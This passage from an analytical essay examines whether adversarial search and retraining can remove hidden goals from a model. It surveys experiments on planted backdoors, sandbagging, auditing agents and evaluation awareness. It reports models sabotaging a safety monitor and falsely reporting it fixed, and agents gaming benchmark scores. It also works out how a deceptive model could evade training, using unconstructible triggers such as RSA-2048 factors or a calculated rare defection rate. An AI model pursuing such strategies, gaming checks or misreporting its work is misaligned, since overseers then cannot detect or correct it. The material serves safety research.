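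Developers could use the idea without the proof by training several versions of M separately and sending the overseer any query on which they disagree. Cohen and colleagues review 2019 experiments in which Menda and colleagues included a rule of this kind in their imitator and found that the imitator was more robust. But if every version acquired the same hidden goal with the same trigger, they would all give the same harmful answer, and the query would not be sent to the overseer.

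### Whether the search can ever be complete

Christiano says the basic problem with adversarial training is that developers will probably miss some failures, however hard they test. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 20th would take 12 days, the 25th over a year, and the 35th about a thousand years. The world is many times more complex than any training procedure, so he concludes that it will inevitably expose many types of failure that developers cannot find.

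At this rate, a faster search finds few extra failures. Doubling its speed lets the developers find one more in the same time, and even the 3,100-fold speedup on the humanoid would add fewer than 12. If the world searches a million times as widely as the developers did, it will find about 20 more failures than they did.

The rate of 2^N is only an illustration, and the real rate could be better or worse. The argument is most convincing against trying to remove every failure, including benign ones, which Christiano already considers impossible. Malign failures may be fewer, and training on one trigger may disable similar ones. Still, a single remaining trigger could cause a catastrophe, and there may be triggers that nobody can write down during training. The aids on Christiano's list that change the task are therefore more promising. Developers can deal with many failures together if suspicious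 reasoning counts as a failure, or if a proof covers a whole range of inputs.

A search may also find nothing because its adversary was weak. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that appeared robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. The missed cases can be ordinary. Agents that on average matched human performance at navigating mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones, which random sampling almost never produced.

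Sometimes researchers can check how much a search missed. Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to estimate how often each agent failed overall, correcting for having sampled risky situations more often. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. They argue that the estimates would have varied far more if the predictor had badly underestimated the risk of some kind of failure. But they knew the true rate only because they had also run 20 million random episodes, and developers could not run enough expensive reviews to measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion.

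In the comments on Christiano's essay, the reader who had doubted verification made a similar point about adversarial training. With enough extra information, the adversary might plausibly find every way the model could fail, but it seemed very hard to give a strong argument that the adversary would do so. The reader also expected worst-case guarantees to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments.

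Another participant questioned this estimate of the resources needed. Acceptable behaviour may be easy to achieve, in the sense that for any given model there is a similar one that always behaves acceptably, while the main task uses almost all of the model's capacity. In that case, checking for acceptable behaviour might add little to the resources needed for training. The reader agreed that resources were not a clear obstruction. This is a good reason to keep the condition in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that always behaving acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder. But a search that needs few resources can still miss failures, and nobody in the exchange explained how developers could know that theirs had found them all.

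## What happened when models were searched and retrained

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on language models, but none of their experiments tests the full amplification proposal, because the searchers were contractors, research teams and AI agents that examined a model from outside. The results are still relevant because the proposal works only if a deliberate search finds failures and training on them removes their causes. So far, there is better evidence that searches can find failures than that retraining removes their causes.

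### Injuries in fan fiction

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a task in which an ordinary person could recognise a failure. A language model read three sentences from a fan-fiction story and wrote the next one. Any sentence that introduced a new physical injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. The researchers trained a second, smaller model, a classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence introduced an injury, instead of training the writing model to avoid injuries. The system kept drawing new sentences until the classifier accepted one. The adversary had to find injuries that the classifier would let through.

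The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and trained a new classifier after each:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand and watched the classifier's score change as they edited. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, and people labelled the paraphrases that the classifier had accepted. This gave 12,514.
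- Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904.

The table shows how long a contractor took, on average, to find a new failure.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier trained on all three attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

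The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one for about $8. Most of the saving came from having people look for failures deliberately, since contractors without the tool took only seven minutes longer to find one.

The retraining worked less well. Without the tool, the time to find a failure rose by a factor of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5, though Ziegler and colleagues report a tripling in their conference abstract. The final classifier stopped most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had missed. Its failures also tended to be milder, such as missing a death that the story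 only implied, but this finding rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test set of 100,033 examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Both were this reliable because they used a very cautious threshold. The final classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. The quality of the stories hardly suffered, because the writing model could always supply another sentence. M could not rely on replacing rejected answers in this way if most good answers to a query looked dangerous.

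In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host, Filan, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He also related the two measures, very loosely, to strategies a deceptively aligned model might use. The model might misbehave only once it had clear evidence of deployment, and the time an adversary needs to find a failure is relevant to that strategy. Or it might misbehave at random, but so rarely that it would probably get through training without doing so. The failure rate on ordinary queries is relevant to this second strategy, but only if the test is large enough. A model that misbehaved on one query in a million would have about a 90% chance of getting through 100,033 queries without a failure.

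One reader of the first public account asked whether the method had worked at all. They had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Going from 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 12 more doublings. The team replied that it had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were few for a model of this size.

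The researchers later said that their first account had been too positive in tone, and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. Follow-up checks showed that the classifier had not really learned to handle tool-assisted examples. It rated more than 99% of a fresh set as less than 50% likely to contain an injury, although people had labelled most of them injurious. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher also produced a story in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

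The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize patterns in the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tactics. More frequent updates might have forced them to find new ones.

In Christiano's terms, these were mostly benign failures, because a classifier that does not notice an implied death has misunderstood the story. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. The researchers concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that only a competent model can cause. Pursuing a hidden goal takes competence, but to know whether a search has found one, researchers usually have to plant it themselves.

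### Looking for goals that researchers planted

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret objective or behaviour and another group tries to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had given the objective of exploiting flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and had trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. The AI company Anthropic later gave an AI agent a challenge that the company had previously set for human teams. The agent could chat with the model and inspect its internals, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it also uncovered the hidden goal.

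A few successes on one model are weak evidence of how often a search would succeed on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

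An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
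| Altered activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that got the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to write a varied set of inputs, run them and give the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the inputs for the same techniques itself, its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat. It often didn't write any, and it never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. This is mildly encouraging for a search that assigns the writing of queries to separate copies of a model. A more capable agent would probably have different success rates, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it might need less help to use its tools well.

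One of the 14 behaviours had a trigger much like the ones that concern developers of M. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when the helper got the model to write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent a clue to the trigger without anyone having to guess it. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. Using the helper, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

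Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

These games are easier than a real search in one respect, because the agent knew every model had something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the three switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported the problem fixed.

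A human auditor had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations generated by Petri. He correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models. He judged each saboteur more than 97% likely to be trying to sabotage the company, and each harmless model less than 50% likely. The automated auditor's summary and scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. It had found damning conversations with the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but its summary omitted those conversations. The average scores did not reveal these two saboteurs either, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst individual scores. If the amplified overseer splits an audit among copies of M, it will need a way to pass one alarming result up to the person without averaging it away.

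None of the saboteurs had learned to conceal anything. The results were much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where the models hid their abilities by imitating weaker models. Under time pressure, the investigators classified one of five models correctly, or two of five when they could also train the models. Several of their methods raised false alarms over harmless quirks in some models. Tests of the models' internals showed promise, but the investigators had trouble interpreting the results and deciding how far to trust them.

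A newer method that examines model internals did better on a simpler problem. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes setting aside the features that a model shares with a panel of other models and examining the rest. The planted objectives included promoting a fictional dessert brand and defending Ptolemaic astronomy. In all six paired runs, across two model families, the feature that matched the planted objective ranked first. But the ranking compared text in which the model was pursuing the objective with text in which it was not, so auditors would first need a query that brings the objective out, which is what the search is supposed to find.

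### What training on failures changed

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues introduced "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then do something harmful. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the harmful behaviour could persist through training on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers. The models then looked safe in evaluation but still had the harmful behaviour.

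A model could end up this way without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose it misbehaves on 99% of queries that contain the trigger and on 5% of queries that resemble them (these numbers are invented). An adversary who doesn't know the trigger will mostly find the lookalikes. Training then penalises misbehaviour where the trigger is absent, and the model can avoid the penalty by detecting the trigger more precisely. Its failure rate falls to zero on the lookalikes but stays at 99% on queries that contain the trigger. A developer who saw only the lookalikes would think the training had worked.

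Retraining was far more effective in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The models were password-locked, meaning they performed badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. Training on a single correct demonstration from the right kind of task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model.

The most likely reason for the difference is which queries the trainers had. A password-locked model misbehaves when the password is missing, so any ordinary task exposes the misbehaviour and training can correct it. A sleeper agent misbehaves only when the trigger is present, so a training set without the trigger gives almost no gradient against the behaviour. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by altering the model's activations, so that the adversary does not need the trigger. If this explanation is right, finding the real trigger makes retraining much easier,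 while finding only lookalikes can make matters worse.

The single demonstration also had to be correct. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* calls for further work on open-ended tasks, where a perfect demonstration may not exist. In amplification, the overseer would supply the demonstration, but the copies of M inside the overseer might also be deliberately underperforming.

The sandbagging investigators also trained models to look for hidden ability. A model that improves far more after a little training than its apparent ability would suggest may have been hiding that ability. They found this somewhat effective, although a harmless model can also improve sharply. Developers could similarly watch for queries on which a little training changes M's behaviour more than expected.

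Training can also change what a model admits about a goal without changing whether it pursues the goal. Many of the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built at first readily confessed their planted behaviours. The researchers automatically searched for prompts that produced confessions, had another model remove the revealing parts of the replies, and trained the models on the edited replies. On new prompts the models confessed much less often, but they still showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original model. A stricter version of this training, which also penalised the original confessions, made the behaviours harder for the agent to discover.

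The researchers wanted this outcome, and preserved the planted behaviour by keeping demonstrations of it in the training data. But their procedure closely resembles the one proposed for M. They searched for inputs that produced a certain kind of output, wrote better outputs and trained on them. Developers could produce the same kind of model by accident if they counted a suspicious admission as a failure and trained M to stop making it.

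*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1, OpenAI's language model, to report its hidden objectives when questioned. In the tests, the objectives came from instructions in the prompt, such as extracting a user's email address or slipping a particular link into a conversation. After training, the model reported its objectives more often but completed them about as often as before. Because the objectives were in the prompt, the training had no lasting goal to remove. A more honest M would still help the search, because developers could act on what it reported.

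### Automated researchers that choose the training

The largest recent experiment on retraining used AI agents to invent the training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure, mostly in models with two to seven billion parameters.

| Failure | What counted as failing |
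|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully for an advantage it did not need |
| Deception | Saying something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support |
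| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the target model. Agents could not copy their own answers or those of any stronger model into the training data, so most methods had the target model generate its own examples. In amplification, by contrast, M learns from a stronger overseer's answers.

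For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The measure of progress on a benchmark *b* was the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the training closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60%, 30% and 15% of the three gaps would score 30%. One that closed 75%, 30% and 0% would score zero, even though both methods have an ordinary average of 35%. Agents therefore couldn't get a good overall score by succeeding on one benchmark while ignoring another.

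The researchers also guarded against methods that only looked successful. They rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They hid one safety benchmark for each failure from the agents, then tested the chosen methods with Petri and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate comparison, agents that worked towards only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to other benchmarks.

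On the hidden benchmark, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Petri's conversations also showed improvement for almost every failure, and most of the gains carried over to the larger models. For the seven failures where experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

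In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the retrained version scored 65% on Petri's measure of alignment, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This score is weaker evidence than the smaller models' scores because Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the Petri score itself.

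These are real improvements in behaviour, and the checks were better than those in most of the earlier work. But all ten failures were common enough to measure. If a hidden goal never showed on a benchmark, the original score would be 1 and the formula's numerator and denominator would both be zero, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first of three main ways automated alignment work could go wrong. They also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

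The agents also sometimes cheated. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data, or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers finally reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

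### Removing a goal or hiding it

Christiano's warning that repeated correction may leave only the failures that developers can't understand applies to any search whose findings they train on. More rounds do not necessarily help. Suppose M has a hidden goal that the search can detect, and each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing the goal, a 10% chance of altering it or its trigger so that the search no longer detects it, and a 60% chance of leaving it detectable. (These numbers are invented.) If the developers retrain until the search finds nothing, the chance that the goal is still there is

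0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 25%

Running the same search more often would not lower this figure. The developers would need a search that could detect the altered goal, or retraining that was more likely to remove goals than to hide them. They would also have trouble estimating the 30% and the 10%, because the search returns the same result for both outcomes.

This is a good argument for Christiano's advice to treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss. A query on which M pursues its own goal is evidence about the whole training process, because that process produced a model with such a goal. In the example, the developers would stop at the first detection and look for the cause. They might change the training questions or return to an earlier round of amplification they still trusted. The search would remain a useful test because they had not trained M to pass it.

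Following this advice takes a lot of resources, and it seems excessive for benign failures. The Redwood researchers had no reason to start again each time their classifier missed a broken arm. Developers could train on benign failures and stop only for malign ones, but they cannot always tell them apart.

An easier precaution is to keep some tests out of the training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. The overseer could write two sets of queries based on different guesses about the trigger, and the developers could train M on only one. If M still fails on the other, the retraining has not removed the goal. A pass is weaker evidence that the goal is gone, because M may have learned to behave well on anything that looks like a test, and both sets may miss the real trigger.

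### How planted goals differ from goals that arise in training

Most of this evidence comes from models in which researchers deliberately planted the problem. That gives them a known answer to check against, but it may also make the problem easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of what a model represents. A goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely. Their results also show that the way researchers plant a behaviour can more than halve the success rate, so nobody can say with much confidence what the rate would be for a goal that wasn't planted.

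Many of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than to goals. A habit of flattering every user gives a model no reason to avoid retraining. The models in *AuditBench* did not disclose their behaviours because their trainers had rewarded non-disclosure on similar prompts. A deceptively aligned model would conceal its goal because it expected to benefit, and it could apply the same reasoning to new kinds of test.

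It is less clear whether planted goals are easier or harder to remove. Researchers often add them in a short burst of training at the end, and behaviour learned that quickly may disappear quickly too. The sandbagging models that recovered after one demonstration could be an example. But planting a behaviour usually means making the model practise it. The models in *AuditBench* that learned from conversations saw 3,000 demonstrations of the planted behaviour. If M had hidden its goal throughout training, it would never have practised acting on it. When the trigger appeared, it would have to work out what to do using skills it had learned for other purposes, and it might do this badly at first.

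Sleeper agents may therefore have a firmer link between a trigger and a particular harmful act than a goal of this second kind would produce. Such a goal may also survive training better than a sleeper agent's behavior does, since a model that could plan might find new ways to pursue the goal after training had blocked the old ones. To compare the two directly, researchers would need a model that had acquired a hidden goal without anyone planting it, and a way to know this without relying on the search.

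## Triggers that nobody can construct during training

Developers can only train on a query that somebody can write. For some triggers, even an adversary that understands M perfectly cannot, during training, write the query that sets off M's hidden goal. The searches described so far relied on the assumption that an adversary could write this query given enough skill, time and knowledge of M.

Christiano gave the best-known example in 2019. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from the RSA Factoring Challenge, which was set up to gauge the security of RSA encryption. It is the product of two large primes that nobody knew when he wrote. Suppose M behaves well until a query contains the two primes, and then acts on its hidden goal. M can recognize the primes by multiplying them, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to find them. Even an adversary that had read every step of M's computation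 could only describe the trigger to the developers, not produce a query containing it. Guessing would not help, because there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right length. Once someone publishes the factors, any user can set off the hidden goal by pasting them into a query.

The example depends on M checking the product properly. If M looked only at the last ten digits, an adversary that understood M could choose any number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and calculate a second number that gives the right ending. M would accept the fake pair, and the developers would have their query. A network that had to multiply two 300-digit numbers in a single step might well take a shortcut like this, so a real trigger could be easier to fake than the one in the example. If M takes no shortcuts, the adversary can only describe the query. Relaxed adversarial training starts from such descriptions, called pseudo-inputs.

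### Whether anyone has the factors

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, which is 2,048 bits (binary digits) long. The public record is RSA-896, which is 896 bits long. *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes how Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 in September. Claude helped him adapt open-source factoring software to graphics processors. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and Weis said it involved no significant speed-up of the factoring algorithm itself.

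Cook estimated in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring an 862-bit number, which had been the record earlier that month. Together with Weis's figures, this suggests that factoring RSA-2048 would take something like 100 billion GPU-years with present algorithms.

A better algorithm could suddenly change the estimate. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that these claims were false. Anthropic then released four papers about a different family of encryption schemes. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two standards in that family, and the results in the other three support the family's security. According to Presse Augsburg's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf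 quantensichere Kryptografie*, the German federal office for information security saw no immediate, large-scale threat to standard encryption methods, but would not rule one out for the foreseeable future, partly because AI systems might produce results that nobody makes public.

M's developers therefore could not predict when this trigger would become available, and the first people to find the factors might keep them secret. ARC makes the more general point that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developers had. A few years after training, a determined user may be able to construct a trigger that nobody could construct at the time.

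### Easy to check and hard to satisfy

Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Some of these conditions have no matching input, which matters if the developers want the adversary to prove that M would misbehave on a real query.

The adversary can prove that the factors of RSA-2048 exist without finding them, by using a mathematical test that shows the number is not prime.

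A commenter on Christiano's example suggested a condition based on SHA-512, a hash function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the string to a text. M's trigger could be a text whose hash is all zeros. Nobody has proved that such a text exists, though it almost certainly does if the function's outputs behave like random strings. The adversary would need around 10¹⁵⁴ attempts to find one by trial and error. The search would be just as hard for everyone else, so M would probably never receive such a text. A trigger is most dangerous when it is much easier to satisfy after deployment than during training.

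Hubinger's example of an input that might not exist was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If the conjecture were false, it would have no proof, and a model that misbehaves only when given one would always behave well. To show that M had a real failure, the adversary would have had to prove the conjecture.

This example is probably out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician at the University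 of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) conflicts with these two accounts. It said on 25 November that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem.

If the proof is correct, an adversary can now use it, although at about 17 million lines it would not fit into an ordinary query. A model with this trigger that finished training in October 2026 could have passed every search its developers ran and then encountered the trigger a month later. Any open conjecture could provide a similar trigger for a model in training today.

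A model could also wait for evidence that deployment has begun. Hubinger's example is the date. Training text comes from the past, so M might behave well until the year is 2030. Anyone can type "2030" into a query, so a model that relied on the date alone would be easy to expose. A model could instead require evidence that is hard to forge, such as hundreds of documents that agree in detail about events after its training. The factors of RSA-2048 would also work, because they would show that somebody had done a computation that the people who trained M could not do.

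### Recognising a test

Nobody has reported a model that learned by itself to wait for a factorisation, but researchers have found that models can often recognise when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test has a trigger of the last kind, since it acts on its goal only when the evidence points to real use.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Humans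 scored 0.92. Both humans and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chat.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published evidence that it does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before they act. Covert behaviour included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

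But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that the more aware the models were of a test, the less often they behaved covertly, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. This does not mean that o3 had a hidden goal, since a model might just have learned that tests reward good behaviour. But in either case, the measured rate of covert behaviour would be too optimistic.

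The same finding suggests that more realistic tests would reveal more misbehaviour, but it is less clear how realistic developers can make them. They could reuse real queries from an earlier deployment, and the overseer could forge others. Queries in which M takes actions are harder to fake, because someone has to simulate the consequences of each action, and M may notice when the simulation is wrong. Greater realism would not help if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, because developers do not know them and so cannot put them in a query.

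Developers could also, as Hubinger suggests, deploy M only on queries that M itself would consider likely in training. Alternatively, they could train M until its expectations about deployment match its expectations about training, so that it "forgets" any difference it knew of. Both ideas require a reliable way to read M's expectations from its internals, because a deceptive model would have a reason to misreport them if asked.

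ARC expects even a deceptive model to occasionally mistake a test for real use, but nobody has measured how often this would happen. Such mistakes are least likely with triggers like the factors of RSA-2048, because a model that multiplies correctly will almost never accept wrong factors.

### Defecting at random

A model that cannot tell deployment from training could still use the strategy Ziegler mentioned, misbehaving at random but very rarely. Hubinger worked out how much developers could learn about such a model from a clean training record.

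Let *p* be the probability that M behaves acceptably at any one step, *n* the number of training steps and *m* the number of deployment steps. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that *p* is the same at every step, including after deployment.

Suppose first that the developers know nothing about *p* and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A model passes *n* steps without a failure with probability pⁿ, so a clean record makes high values of *p* more plausible. After *n* clean steps, the probability density of *p* is (n + 1)pⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal 1. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean steps over this density gives

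P(no failure in deployment) = ∫₀¹ pᵐ · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

P(at least one failure) = m/(m + n + 1)

After 1,000,000 clean training steps, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 deployment steps is therefore 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. Over 1,000,000 deployment steps, it is almost exactly 50%. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the developers would need about a trillion clean training steps.

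Now suppose that M is deceptive and chooses *p* for itself. It succeeds if it gets through training without a failure and then misbehaves at least once in deployment, so it maximises

pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

If M misbehaves too often, training will catch it, and if it misbehaves too rarely, it may never act at all. Setting the slope with respect to *p* to zero gives

n·pⁿ⁻¹ − (m + n)·pᵐ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ = 0, so pᵐ = n/(m + n)

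The chance of at least one failure in deployment is 1 − pᵐ, which is m/(m + n). With a million training steps, this is again about 1% for 10,000 deployment steps and 50% for a million. In the shorter deployment, M would misbehave about once in a million steps and have a 37% chance of getting through training without misbehaving. In the longer one, it would misbehave about once in 1.4 million steps and get through training half the time.

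Although the two formulas give nearly the same numbers, a clean record is much better evidence in the first situation, where the model doesn't choose its own failure rate. Hubinger notes that treating all values of *p* as equally likely is conservative, since it allows for models that fail constantly. Suppose the developers start out 90% confident that M never misbehaves, and that training and deployment each last a million steps. If they spread the other 10% evenly over all values of *p*, a clean record nearly eliminates that 10%, and the chance of a failure in deployment falls to about one in 18 million. If the other 10% is instead the probability that M is deceptive and chooses its own rate, the chance of a failure after a clean record is about one in 38, because a deceptive M passes training half the time.

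A catastrophe is less likely if it requires more than one failure. With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, Hubinger's approximations give a risk of about 0.02% if M has to misbehave twice, and about one in 25 million if the two failures have to be consecutive. The benefit is much smaller in a long deployment. With a million deployment steps, requiring two failures lowers the risk only from 50% to about 36%.

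Continuing to train M after deployment does not solve the problem by itself. In this calculation, a step counts as deployment rather than training if the developers could not recover from a failure. M's decisions with irreversible effects therefore count towards *m* even if the developers are still updating its parameters. Further training could help if it let the developers intervene after an early failure, so that M would have to fail several times to do lasting harm.

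Even when M can't distinguish training from deployment, it may treat some queries as more important than others. A model that misbehaved mainly on high-stakes queries could fail as often overall as one that misbehaved regardless of the stakes, but do much more damage.

### When a model can partly recognise training

Real models are somewhere between these cases, since they can recognise some tests but not all of them. A small extension of Hubinger's formula shows how quickly partial recognition makes a clean record less informative. Suppose M misbehaves only on queries with features that are *T* times as common in deployment as in training. If it misbehaves at a rate of *q* in deployment, its rate in training is q/T. The same calculation then applies with n/T in place of *n*, as long as both rates are small and enough deployment queries have the features:

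P(at least one failure) ≈ m/(m + n/T)

The table gives the result after a million clean training steps.

| How many times as common the features are in deployment (*T*) | 10,000 deployment steps | 1,000,000 deployment steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

If *T* is 1,000, a million clean steps count as only a thousand. For the factors of RSA-2048, *T* has no upper limit because the feature never appears in training, so no number of clean steps would help.

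More realistic tests lower *T*, and even imperfect ones help. Reducing *T* from 1,000 to 10 cuts the risk in the shorter deployment from 91% to 9%. But developers would have to lower *T* for the queries that are most revealing to M. A score like Gemini's 0.83 is an average over all transcripts, and a model could ignore the ambiguous queries and wait for an unambiguous one.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

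Developers might still recognise a trigger in deployment even if nobody could construct it beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker takes a function and changes what it does on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. A class of functions is "defendable" if the defender can do this with high enough probability. Defence is possible because the attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random.

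One defence is to run the suspect function on many random inputs and train a fresh copy on the results. The random inputs will almost certainly miss the trigger, so the copy learns only the ordinary behaviour. When a new input arrives, the defender compares the two functions' outputs, and a disagreement suggests that the input is the trigger. The paper proves that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The reverse is not true. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easier to defend than to learn.

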